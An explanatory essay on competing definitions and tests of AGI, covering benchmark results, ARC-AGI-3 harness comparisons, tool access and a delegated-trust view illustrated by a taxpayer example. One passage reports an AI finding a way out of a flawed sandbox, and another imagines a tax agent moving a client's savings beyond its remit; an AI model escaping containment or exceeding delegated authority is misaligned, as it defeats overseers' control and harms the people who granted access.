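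When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The best result rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, partly because of better harnesses.

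Even 41.3% is not "most", and freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs because they come with a written brief and a clear end. On the other hand, the index gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough. Another benchmark of professional tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, shows how much this can matter. Astra passed 42.6% of its 122 tasks, which cover 55 sub-industries, but has an overall score of 73.1%, perhaps because the score gives credit for partly completed work. If Fable 5.2's successors keep improving at close to the recent rate, they will soon pass half of the Remote Labor Index. That would satisfy the charter for this kind of work, and people would then disagree about how much other work resembles it.

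### Learning something new

A system could pass all of these tests because its developers trained it on very similar tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests that ARC Prize now runs, made this objection to benchmarks in 2019. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two trainees are equally skilled at preparing tax returns, but one learned from 20 examples and the other needed 20,000. By this definition, the first is more intelligent.

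ARC Prize's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize says a player has to explore, form a model of how the game works, work out the goal, and plan a way to reach it. It compares systems with ordinary people who are also new to the games. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, and is averaged over the games, so failing one game lowers the score but doesn't disqualify the system.

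Astra came close to a perfect score in its better harness, but ARC Prize did not conclude that it was AGI. One reason for caution is that the action count starts with the game, so it leaves out earlier experience, which Chollet wanted to take into account. Astra was trained on far more text than any human player could read in a lifetime. The games also cover only some abilities. In *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He added that the "G" probably means "there will never be a single test."

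### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared what was known about the model with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These tests include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do ordinary jobs. For two of the oldest tests, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. These were Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain.

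OpenAI reported very uneven scores for Astra. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. But it got only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The AGI Society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and that nobody had tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

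It also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a different system produced it. The distinction matters for any definition that requires generality, because a company that owns a superb translator, chess program and theorem prover has three narrow systems and no AGI.

The five definitions do not agree on whether Astra is AGI, so anyone who calls it AGI "by the standard definition" without further explanation has picked one of them. Nobody can calculate Astra's score on Legg and Hutter's formula, and Hendrycks and colleagues have not published its score on their ten domains. Its results in mathematics go far beyond the "Emerging" level at which Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, but whether it is competent at *most* cognitive tasks depends on a list of tasks that they never wrote. It has nearly reached the maximum score on ARC Prize's test, but it is far from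 doing most of the work in the Remote Labor Index.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Seven months before Astra's launch, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that existing language models were already AGI (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They also think that the search for a decisive test is a mistake. People judge each other's intelligence by accumulating evidence from conversation and problem-solving, without relying on a single test or looking inside each other's heads to check for understanding. Their central argument is that the same standard should apply to machines.

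The four academics sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which the academics don't require because so few people make them. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is now some evidence in the third.

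They answer several objections by pointing to people or imagined beings that would fail the same requirement. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence doesn't require much movement. An Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation. A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. This last answer directly challenges Chollet, who considers the faster learner more intelligent. Learning speed matters to an employer whose work changes every month, though not to one who needs a chess player today.

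Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, notes that the four define AGI by what humans can do, yet accuse critics of a bias towards humans when they include tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. The difference is important because a system could be intelligent and fairly general without being able to do *almost all* human cognitive tasks. Early in 2026, the best agents completed fewer than one in twenty projects in the Remote Labor Index. The four could reply that hardly any individual could complete most of those projects either, since few architects are also animators and game developers. That reply is fair if AGI is compared with one person, but not if it is compared with people in general.

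In *AI and the human mind*, a reply later published in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) denies that the two cases are alike. He argues that people have no rival explanation for each other's clever behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know how they operate. The models learn to predict the next token, or fragment of text, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what they do without assuming any intelligence. To establish AGI, he says, researchers would need evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

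This standard seems impossible to meet. Everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, so no computer could qualify, although Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail too. Knowing what engineers trained a model to do is also different from knowing how the model does it. Evolution favoured humans who had surviving children, but that doesn't explain how an accountant finds an error in a tax return. One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, says in Johnson's account that researchers still lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged.

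Writing at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for treating people and machines differently. A large enough table of prepared answers could in principle pass any typed test, he argues, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so the source of an answer is relevant evidence. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes. Likewise, a good answer is strong evidence of intelligence when it comes from an unaided human, because the listener already knows that humans are intelligent, and weaker evidence when it comes from a machine.

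Maudlin is right that a machine's origin affects what its answers show. The table proves that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it is less useful for judging real systems, because a table of realistic size can't contain answers to games and problems that nobody had invented when it was built. Maudlin responds that the table's size doesn't matter, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller. But the two sides disagree about whether language models are unintelligent.

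Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published another reply in Nature. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that claims of AGI's arrival confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, concedes that language models have correctly solved some open mathematical problems but denies that this amounts to general intelligence. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025), which is part of the background, lists seven differences between how people and language models reach judgements, including their experience, motivation and causal reasoning. When a model's answer sounds plausible, a reader can feel well informed although nobody has weighed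 the evidence.

How much this matters depends on whether AGI is a claim about what a system does or about how it does it. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave out how a system works, so even Maudlin's table would be AGI on their definition if someone could build it and it really did everything. On this view, a difference in method matters when it causes failures. If an agent invents a tax deduction because it sounds right, a good enough test should reveal that, and the agent should lose marks for it.

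### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of recent AGI claims often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by naming some task as the mark of real intelligence and then, when a machine does it, saying that the task never required intelligence. The history partly supports this accusation. Legg and Hutter mention that memory and arithmetic tasks in intelligence tests were once considered hallmarks of human intelligence and are now trivial for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as AI systems master mathematics and art. Morris and colleagues reject the Turing test partly because language models pass some versions of it.

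But a machine can show that a test was bad by passing it. Many people believed that only a broadly intelligent machine could play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue, a narrow system, did it by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The sensible conclusion was that chess doesn't require general intelligence, and people could reach it without changing their standard for general intelligence. Separately, Morris and colleagues distrust the Turing test because it often measures how easily people are fooled, as Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chatbot had already shown in 1966.

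The answer works only if critics can point to something the system can't do or a shortcut it took. This was easy with Deep Blue, which couldn't play if someone changed the rules of chess. Critics of Astra also have to identify a limit or a shortcut, and can't just assume there was a trick. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) avoids that kind of assumption when discussing SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs that overstated what models could do. It says the flaw doesn't show that the ability is absent, "only that this instrument cannot establish its presence."

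The same paper argues that no machine will ever achieve AGI, because living things, and complex systems in general, are non-ergodic. This roughly means that the statistics of their past behaviour are not a reliable guide to their future behaviour, and the paper concludes that no mathematical model can capture them. Someone who believes this can reject a test result without changing their standard, because they never agreed that a test could settle the matter. But no achievement by a machine, even doing every job in the economy, could change their mind unless they also accept that their theory predicts a specific failure by machines.

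Definitions can also make AGI easier to reach. In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that the first stage of AGI was happening. Forrester defines a "competent AGI" as one that acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Morris and colleagues would classify a system competent in only one domain as narrow, and OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

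Both sides can protect themselves by committing to a standard in advance. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did this by listing ten very different tasks and saying that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. If one system did eight of the tasks and Marcus was still unconvinced, he would have to explain what was wrong with a test he helped write. The AGI Society notes that Marcus cited this list in response to Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived.

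Developers can train for a fixed public list, so *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a version of the Turing test in which a judge designs the tasks and doesn't reveal them beforehand to the AI or to the people who take the same test. ARC Prize replaces its benchmarks as systems improve, for a similar reason. Developers will suspect that the testers intend to keep inventing tasks until the machine fails. The testers can reduce that suspicion by announcing the pass mark first and giving every new task to people as well. If people fail a task as often as the machine does, the task hasn't revealed a human ability that the machine lacks.

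## Whether tools and surrounding software count as part of the system

Besides choosing tasks and a pass mark, testers have to decide whether they are testing a model alone or together with its tools and surrounding software. On the tool-access view, much of the disagreement about AGI comes from confusing the two. People see a model fail and conclude that it lacks an ability, when it may only lack a place to keep notes or a login the task requires.

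### The argument that only the tools are missing

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Current models can already reason well enough for almost all human cognitive work.
2. When they fail, the usual cause is missing memory, tools or access.
3. Engineers can supply these without new science.
4. Therefore AGI already exists, or is one engineering step away.

*AGI is Here*, the LessWrong post from February 2026, argues roughly this. Its author says that in 2018 he would have expected AGI to be able to think, plan, achieve goals, and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He finds it hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, then about two weeks old, could do the first three. He admits that they couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he attributes this to their harnesses. He is confident that the same models could make one given a few weeks and some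 advances in robotics, perhaps using millions of tokens. He calls this "minimum viable AGI". However, advances in robotics are a bigger step than a new harness, so his example fits the third premise badly.

The conclusion also conflates two claims, that AGI exists and that it is close. One commenter on the post separates them by calling AGI "latent". He thinks no current model counts as AGI, but that a sufficiently advanced harness around current models would produce a good enough imitation. Another says AGI is "one unhobbling away", meaning engineers only have to remove whatever stops a model from using the intelligence it has. He expects this to take up to two years.

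Other commenters doubt that engineering is enough. One points to continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. Current systems substitute for it by looking up documents and summarising earlier conversations, and he thinks a proper solution requires a change in how models are built, which might take six months or six years. Another suspects that agents that update their own notes and work in groups already have a weak form of continual learning. But he would have expected this to happen a year earlier, so he distrusts his own judgement.

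### One model in two harnesses

The best evidence about harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover what each action does. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

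ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco to set a human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level, who may be quicker than the average person.

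A system that matches the baseline gets full marks for a level. Extra moves lower the score sharply because the scoring rule squares the ratio of the baseline's moves to the system's. If the median person needed 10 moves and the system needs 20, it gets 25%. At 50 moves it would get 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there. A system that forgets what a key does and has to find out again will lose marks quickly.

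When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, it refused to use a special harness for its official scores, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize had already seen a harness from Duke University raise Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% but leave it at 0% on another game. The first result fits the tool-access view, since the same model could win once it had suitable support, but the second does not. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses designed for particular games partly measure their designers' intelligence.

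In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup was holding back its model GPT-5.6 Sol, because agents do best when they remember what they have done. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). Sol had a record of its moves, but not of the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

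ARC Prize replied that it leaves out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But when Astra arrived in September, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes for itself. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

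| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores come from different rows, so the difference between them only roughly measures the harness's effect. At the same level of effort, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 points. Astra's worst result with it was 34 points better than its best result without it. Changing the effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Perhaps Astra spent much of its effort in the Standard harness reworking what it had already understood. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, at $17,000 to $23,000 each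 compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

However, the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of help in July, Sol scored only 38.3%, even though it played public games that ARC Prize considers easier than the private ones used for Astra. Without that help, Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and Astra scored 62.7%. Astra did far better than Sol both with and without the help, and both models did better when they could remember their reasoning.

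ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under them. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% (EconoTimes, 2026).

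Newer models still score much higher with the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% with the Provider Adapter, but it scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the Provider Adapter but 49.8% in the Standard harness, far behind the leader there, Claude Fable 5.2, at 81.2%.

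Even the Standard harness doesn't test a bare model. Commercial models already come with software for planning, memory, running code and checking their own work, as Duraisamy points out in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*. ARC Prize can't see what happens on a company's servers, and it acknowledges in its paper that models may use tools there. The foundation also expects the best ideas for harnesses to end up inside models, as happened with chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in written steps. Researchers first got existing models to do this from outside, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. If developers keep moving functions from the harness into the model, the boundary between the two is a poor basis for deciding what counts as AGI.

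### Missing skills and missing software

Todd has two replies to people who say that models only need the right scaffolding (another word for a harness). One is that some of the models' shortcomings are gaps in skill. Early in 2026 he thought AI was worse than almost all humans at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it, and judging how confident to be in a statement. A system that lets a customer talk it into selling at a loss already has access to the vending machine but lacks judgement. Some of his examples have dated quickly. He mentioned that leading models couldn't finish a Pokémon game, but by July OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one.

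ARC Prize's earlier results also seemed to show a lack of skill. The foundation examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and found three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. But a player who has lost track of earlier plans will also appear to reason badly, so the cause of such errors isn't always clear.

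Researchers can find the cause of a failure by changing either the model or the harness while keeping the other fixed. If a better harness fixes the failure, the model already had most of the skills it needed. If a better model fixes it, the old model lacked some skill. Both the harness and the model limited GPT-5.6 Sol, because better memory nearly tripled its score but still left it far below the human baseline.

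This works only if the harness doesn't contain the solution. To make the point, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made, so its score doesn't measure any model's ability. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a less obvious case, in which the model writes its own programs but follows a method that people devised. The harness makes the model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored about 99% on the public games.

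Todd's other reply applies even if models have enough raw intelligence. He says that getting the scaffolding right is a big part of the challenge, and that if nobody has built it, AGI doesn't exist yet. A surgeon who has left her instruments at home can still operate, in the ordinary sense, because she only has to fetch them, but no surgeon could operate, however skilled, if the instruments hadn't been invented. People who call AGI "latent" can agree with Todd about this and disagree only about how much work remains.

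Evidence from this year's ARC Prize competition suggests that the work requires no scientific breakthrough but takes more than a single step. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that runs a freely available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on one graphics card with no internet connection. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, higher than Astra's score in the Standard harness, though under different conditions. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, including how to compress the model and manage its memory, rather than to any single component. All of this effort went into performing well on two kinds of puzzle.

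Scaffolding can also become a hindrance. 卜's *OpenAI总裁*, a Chinese report on Greg Brockman's interview with the newsletter Stratechery, says OpenAI had written detailed instructions showing its models the right way to do things inside the company. Brockman compared these instructions to training wheels and said they made Astra perform worse, because it could find better methods by itself.

### Pencils, notebooks and colleagues

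People also depend on equipment and colleagues. One of Todd's readers pointed out that mathematicians rely on pencil, paper and software. Few accountants could handle a multinational company's taxes alone, but nobody concludes that accountants lack ability. A defender of the tool-access view can therefore object that critics expect a model to work without help that they would allow any person.

The complaint is reasonable, but it only justifies testing people and machines under similar conditions. Examiners forbid calculators when testing arithmetic and allow them when testing whether someone can do a job. ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, but they could remember their plans from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions in this respect than the Standard harness, because it lets Astra keep its train of thought. ARC Prize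 also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, fight guards and predict patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Astra in the Standard harness is more like someone who forgets his thoughts between moves and has to rely on a diary. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a similar person in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because he uses the notebook as she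 uses her memory. In their view, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. They don't extend this to every object a person uses. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically accepts what he reads there.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, nobody can exclude a harness from the system just because it is outside the trained network. Notes that an agent always has and uses would be part of the system, just as Otto's notebook is part of his mind. The 99.9% would then measure the ability of a system made up of Astra and its preserved reasoning.

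But the extended mind argument doesn't show that the model had the ability all along, since Otto doesn't know where the museum is without his notebook. It therefore supports Todd against anyone who credits a model with what it could do in a harness that nobody has built. The argument also doesn't show that the enlarged system is general, because a notebook full of advice about one game would help Otto only with that game.

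Some philosophers, including Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reject the argument because a tool can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. People who define AGI by what a system does can avoid this dispute by measuring what a model and its harness achieve together, without deciding whether the harness is thinking.

It is harder to decide whether human helpers count as part of the system. A commenter on *AGI is Here*, who couldn't get a model to extract sections from books reliably, suggested that the author was mistaking "an LLM plus a LW [LessWrong] user piloting it patiently" for AGI. The author says he gives his models several hundred lines of instructions and admits he often fills gaps for them. If a user makes the plan, notices the mistakes and decides when the work is finished, the two together may be very capable, but much of the ability is the user's. It would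 be more natural to say that the AI extends the user's mind.

A sensible rule is to count tools and software as part of the system if they stay the same from task to task and no person has to adapt or operate them. The Provider Adapter counts under this rule because preserving a model's reasoning and condensing its history are useful for any long task. A harness that people designed around particular games does not count, nor does help from a patient user.

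### Access that engineers build and access that people grant

The "access" in the tool-access view covers two things. One is engineered access, which is memory and software that an engineer can add. If a tax agent can't finish a return because it no longer has last year's figures, an engineer can add a store of notes. If it can't read the tax authority's website, an engineer can give it a browser.

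Suppose the agent has all of that but still can't finish, because the taxpayer won't share her password, the bank won't let software approve a payment, and the law requires a person to sign. Better engineering might lead these people to change their minds, but the decision is still theirs. Someone has to grant the agent accounts, money and permission to act, and can also refuse, set limits or take them back.

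The premise that engineers can supply whatever is missing is therefore true, at most, of engineered access. One option for a defender of the tool-access view is to set granted access aside and ask what the agent would do if it had permission. Testers can find out with a copy of the tax website and a bank account holding pretend money, so nobody has to trust the agent with anything real. But the defender is then applying the capability view to a model and its harness together.

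Alternatively, she can insist that an agent without permission isn't AGI yet, because it can't actually do the work. The last step to AGI is then a decision by taxpayers, banks and lawmakers, which will depend largely on whether they are willing to rely on the agent. This is close to the trust view but not quite the same, because people can withhold permission for reasons other than distrust. For example, a bank might shut out a rival's agent even though it knows the agent is reliable.

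Asking what an agent could do if it had permission is the better way to judge its ability, because otherwise the same software could be AGI in one country but not in a neighbour with stricter banks. But a simulated office with pretend money can't fully show how an agent would deal with a real client over ten years, so testers can get some of the evidence about its ability only after people have given it access.

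Computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, has greatly expanded what agents can technically access. Astra doesn't need a special connector for each program, and Brockman told Stratechery that this opens up many programs that AI couldn't use before because they had no interface for it. But even if an agent can operate any bank's website, the customer still has to decide whether to let it log in. Brockman acknowledged that companies still need guardrails, supervision and ways of tracking what agents do.

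Computer use can also make that decision more serious. A developer can limit a connector to one function, such as reading invoices, but an agent that works through an employee's screen may be able to do anything the employee can. The lack of a connector used to keep AI out of many programs whether or not anyone had considered the risks, but now the account's owner has to consider them.

AI systems sometimes get access that nobody meant them to have. Brockman admitted in the same interview that an AI had found a creative way out of a flawed sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) in a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Incidents like this give people a reason to hesitate before granting access, even to an agent they know can do the job.

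## The argument that AGI arrives through delegated trust

An agent that can prepare a tax return may still go unused because a taxpayer, bank or legislature won't let it act. Supporters of the trust view conclude that the last step to AGI is a change in people rather than in software. But being "willing" to delegate could mean that people feel at ease with a system, depend on it, have stopped checking it, or have given it authority to act, and these can happen at different times.

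### One taxpayer over five years

Suppose Ruth uses the same tax agent every spring, and its software never changes. In the first year she feels comfortable with the agent and enjoys asking it questions, but this commits her to nothing, and she prepares the return herself. In the second year she relies on the agent. She sets aside one evening for her taxes instead of a weekend because she expects its draft to be mostly right, though she still checks every line against her papers. In the third year she trusts it. She copies its figures into the official form without checking them and would feel let down if they were wrong, but she still signs and sends the return herself. In the fourth year she delegates to the agent by giving it her login and letting it sign and file, so she has handed over authority and access along with the task.

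In the fifth year she hears that the agent misread a neighbour's pension, and she stops trusting it. But she has flu on the day of the deadline, so she lets it file again and lies awake worrying. She has delegated the filing without trusting the agent or feeling comfortable about it.

The agent's software and trustworthiness stayed the same throughout. Its trustworthiness consists of how often it gets returns right, whether it asks when it is unsure, and whether it keeps to the job. In a society where everyone behaved like Ruth, AGI would arrive in the first year if it required only comfort, in the third if it required trust, and in the fourth if it required delegation.

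The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), uses the example of a local shop to explain the difference between reliance and trust. After someone has poisoned food on its shelves, customers with nowhere else to buy food may keep going there, but with suspicion. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. In her view, trust involves depending on another person's good will, and not just on their habits or fears. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. Many later philosophers treat the possibility of betrayal as the mark of trust, but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down". The milder phrase suits software better, since Ruth could feel let down by her agent without accusing it of betrayal.

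Baier also connects trust with delegation. When one person entrusts another with something she values, the other has some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intentions, because she has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her. A tax agent that also moved its client's savings to a better account would make the same mistake. Trustworthiness therefore includes staying within the limits of what was delegated, as well as skill.

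Requiring good will for trust is awkward for the trust view, because people could then trust an AI system only if it had good will, and otherwise could trust only its makers. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another kind of trust, in which people rely on something while putting its reliability out of mind. They can trust objects in this way. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests each step, whereas on pavement she walks without thinking about the ground. Nguyen rejects the idea that trust in a product is always really trust in its manufacturer. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's intentions. Nguyen's account is more useful to the trust view than Baier's, because people can stop questioning an agent without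 first deciding whether it means well.

Delegation involves more than either kind of trust. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as a series of decisions that assign a task, transfer authority and responsibility, set boundaries, and establish who is accountable for the result. Trust is one way to manage the risk of delegating, and monitoring is another. The paper recommends "trust calibration", or matching trust to the real abilities of whoever receives the task. Ruth's trust rose and fell while her agent stayed the same, so her trust can't have been well calibrated in every year.

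### The argument in four steps

The case for the trust view runs as follows:

1. People have not agreed on a level of ability at which a system becomes AGI.
2. What they expect from AGI is work done without supervision.
3. Work gets done without supervision only if people grant a system authority and stop checking its results.
4. Therefore people's willingness to do this settles when AGI arrives.

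No standard text defends all four steps of the trust view, though several authors come close to parts of it. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions of AGI and related ideas. The closest to the trust view is a 2023 account by Attard-Frost, in which the people who measure intelligence take part in "collectively constructing" it. But Attard-Frost presented this as an account of intelligence, not as a definition of AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classifies some accounts of AGI as social, meaning that they measure a system among other agents instead of alone, which has little to do with whether society trusts the system.

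The most famous precedent is Alan Turing's 1950 prediction about language. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted." He was too optimistic about the date. Even in 2026, after four academics argued in Nature that language models had reached human-level intelligence, the journal published at least two rebuttals.

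Turing's prediction concerns attitudes, as the trust view does, but he didn't say that a change in how people talk would make machines think. He had opened the paper by calling it absurd to settle whether machines can think with a Gallup poll. The prediction also doesn't involve delegation, since a person can sincerely say that a machine thinks and still refuse to give it her bank password. Ronald and Sipper later imagined a machine that had passed Turing's test and asked whether it would be of any use to people. They concluded that machines taking part in social transactions would raise unresolved questions of trust and responsibility.

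Scholars disagree about how much Turing thought intelligence depended on human reactions. In a 1948 report he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Shlomo Danziger takes him to mean that a machine would be intelligent if society came to see it that way. Diane Proudfoot disagrees in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), citing Turing's remark about Gallup polls and his habit of mocking public attitudes to machines. She thinks he treated intelligence more as some philosophers treat colour. They say an object is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. Similarly, on her reading, a machine thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the imitation game. Only reactions under the game's conditions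 count, because keeping the machine out of sight and having it compete with a real person limits prejudice and gullibility.

Dan Shipper, who runs the newsletter and software company Every, gives the closest modern statement of the trust view. In Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* (2025), he proposes that AGI arrives when it "makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously." He compares AI to a baby who learns to tolerate longer separations from its parents. The first coding assistants completed a line and stopped, while the agents of mid-2025 could work for 5 to 20 minutes without stopping. Shipper likes his definition because anyone can observe whether people leave their agents on. He also thinks the threshold is binary and irreversible, since nobody can uninvent such an agent.

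However, this test is economic and only partly about trust. Shipper lists five things an agent would need: continuous learning, memory, the ability to set and pursue goals, the initiative to contact its user, and "trust and reliability". The first four are abilities, and reliability is at least partly one. The test also depends on the price of computing. Suppose an agent costs $20 a night to run and does $15 worth of useful work. If the price of computing halves, it makes sense to leave the agent on, even though its abilities and its owner's trust have not changed. The threshold may also be reversible, because owners can switch their agents off again if prices rise or the agents make an expensive mistake.

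A reader of Every objected that servers and fridges also run all the time, and that this doesn't make them intelligent. Shipper can answer that a fridge doesn't learn or choose goals, but then those abilities distinguish an AGI from a fridge, rather than people's decision to keep it running. A blog post, *The AGI Question Nobody Is Asking Correctly*, contrasts his definition with one from the investment firm Sequoia, which says that AGI is "the ability to figure things out" and has already arrived. According to the post, Sequoia is measuring capability while Shipper is measuring trust and autonomy. That is a fair description, but it omits the cost of running the AI, which also matters in Shipper's definition.

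### Three readings of the conclusion

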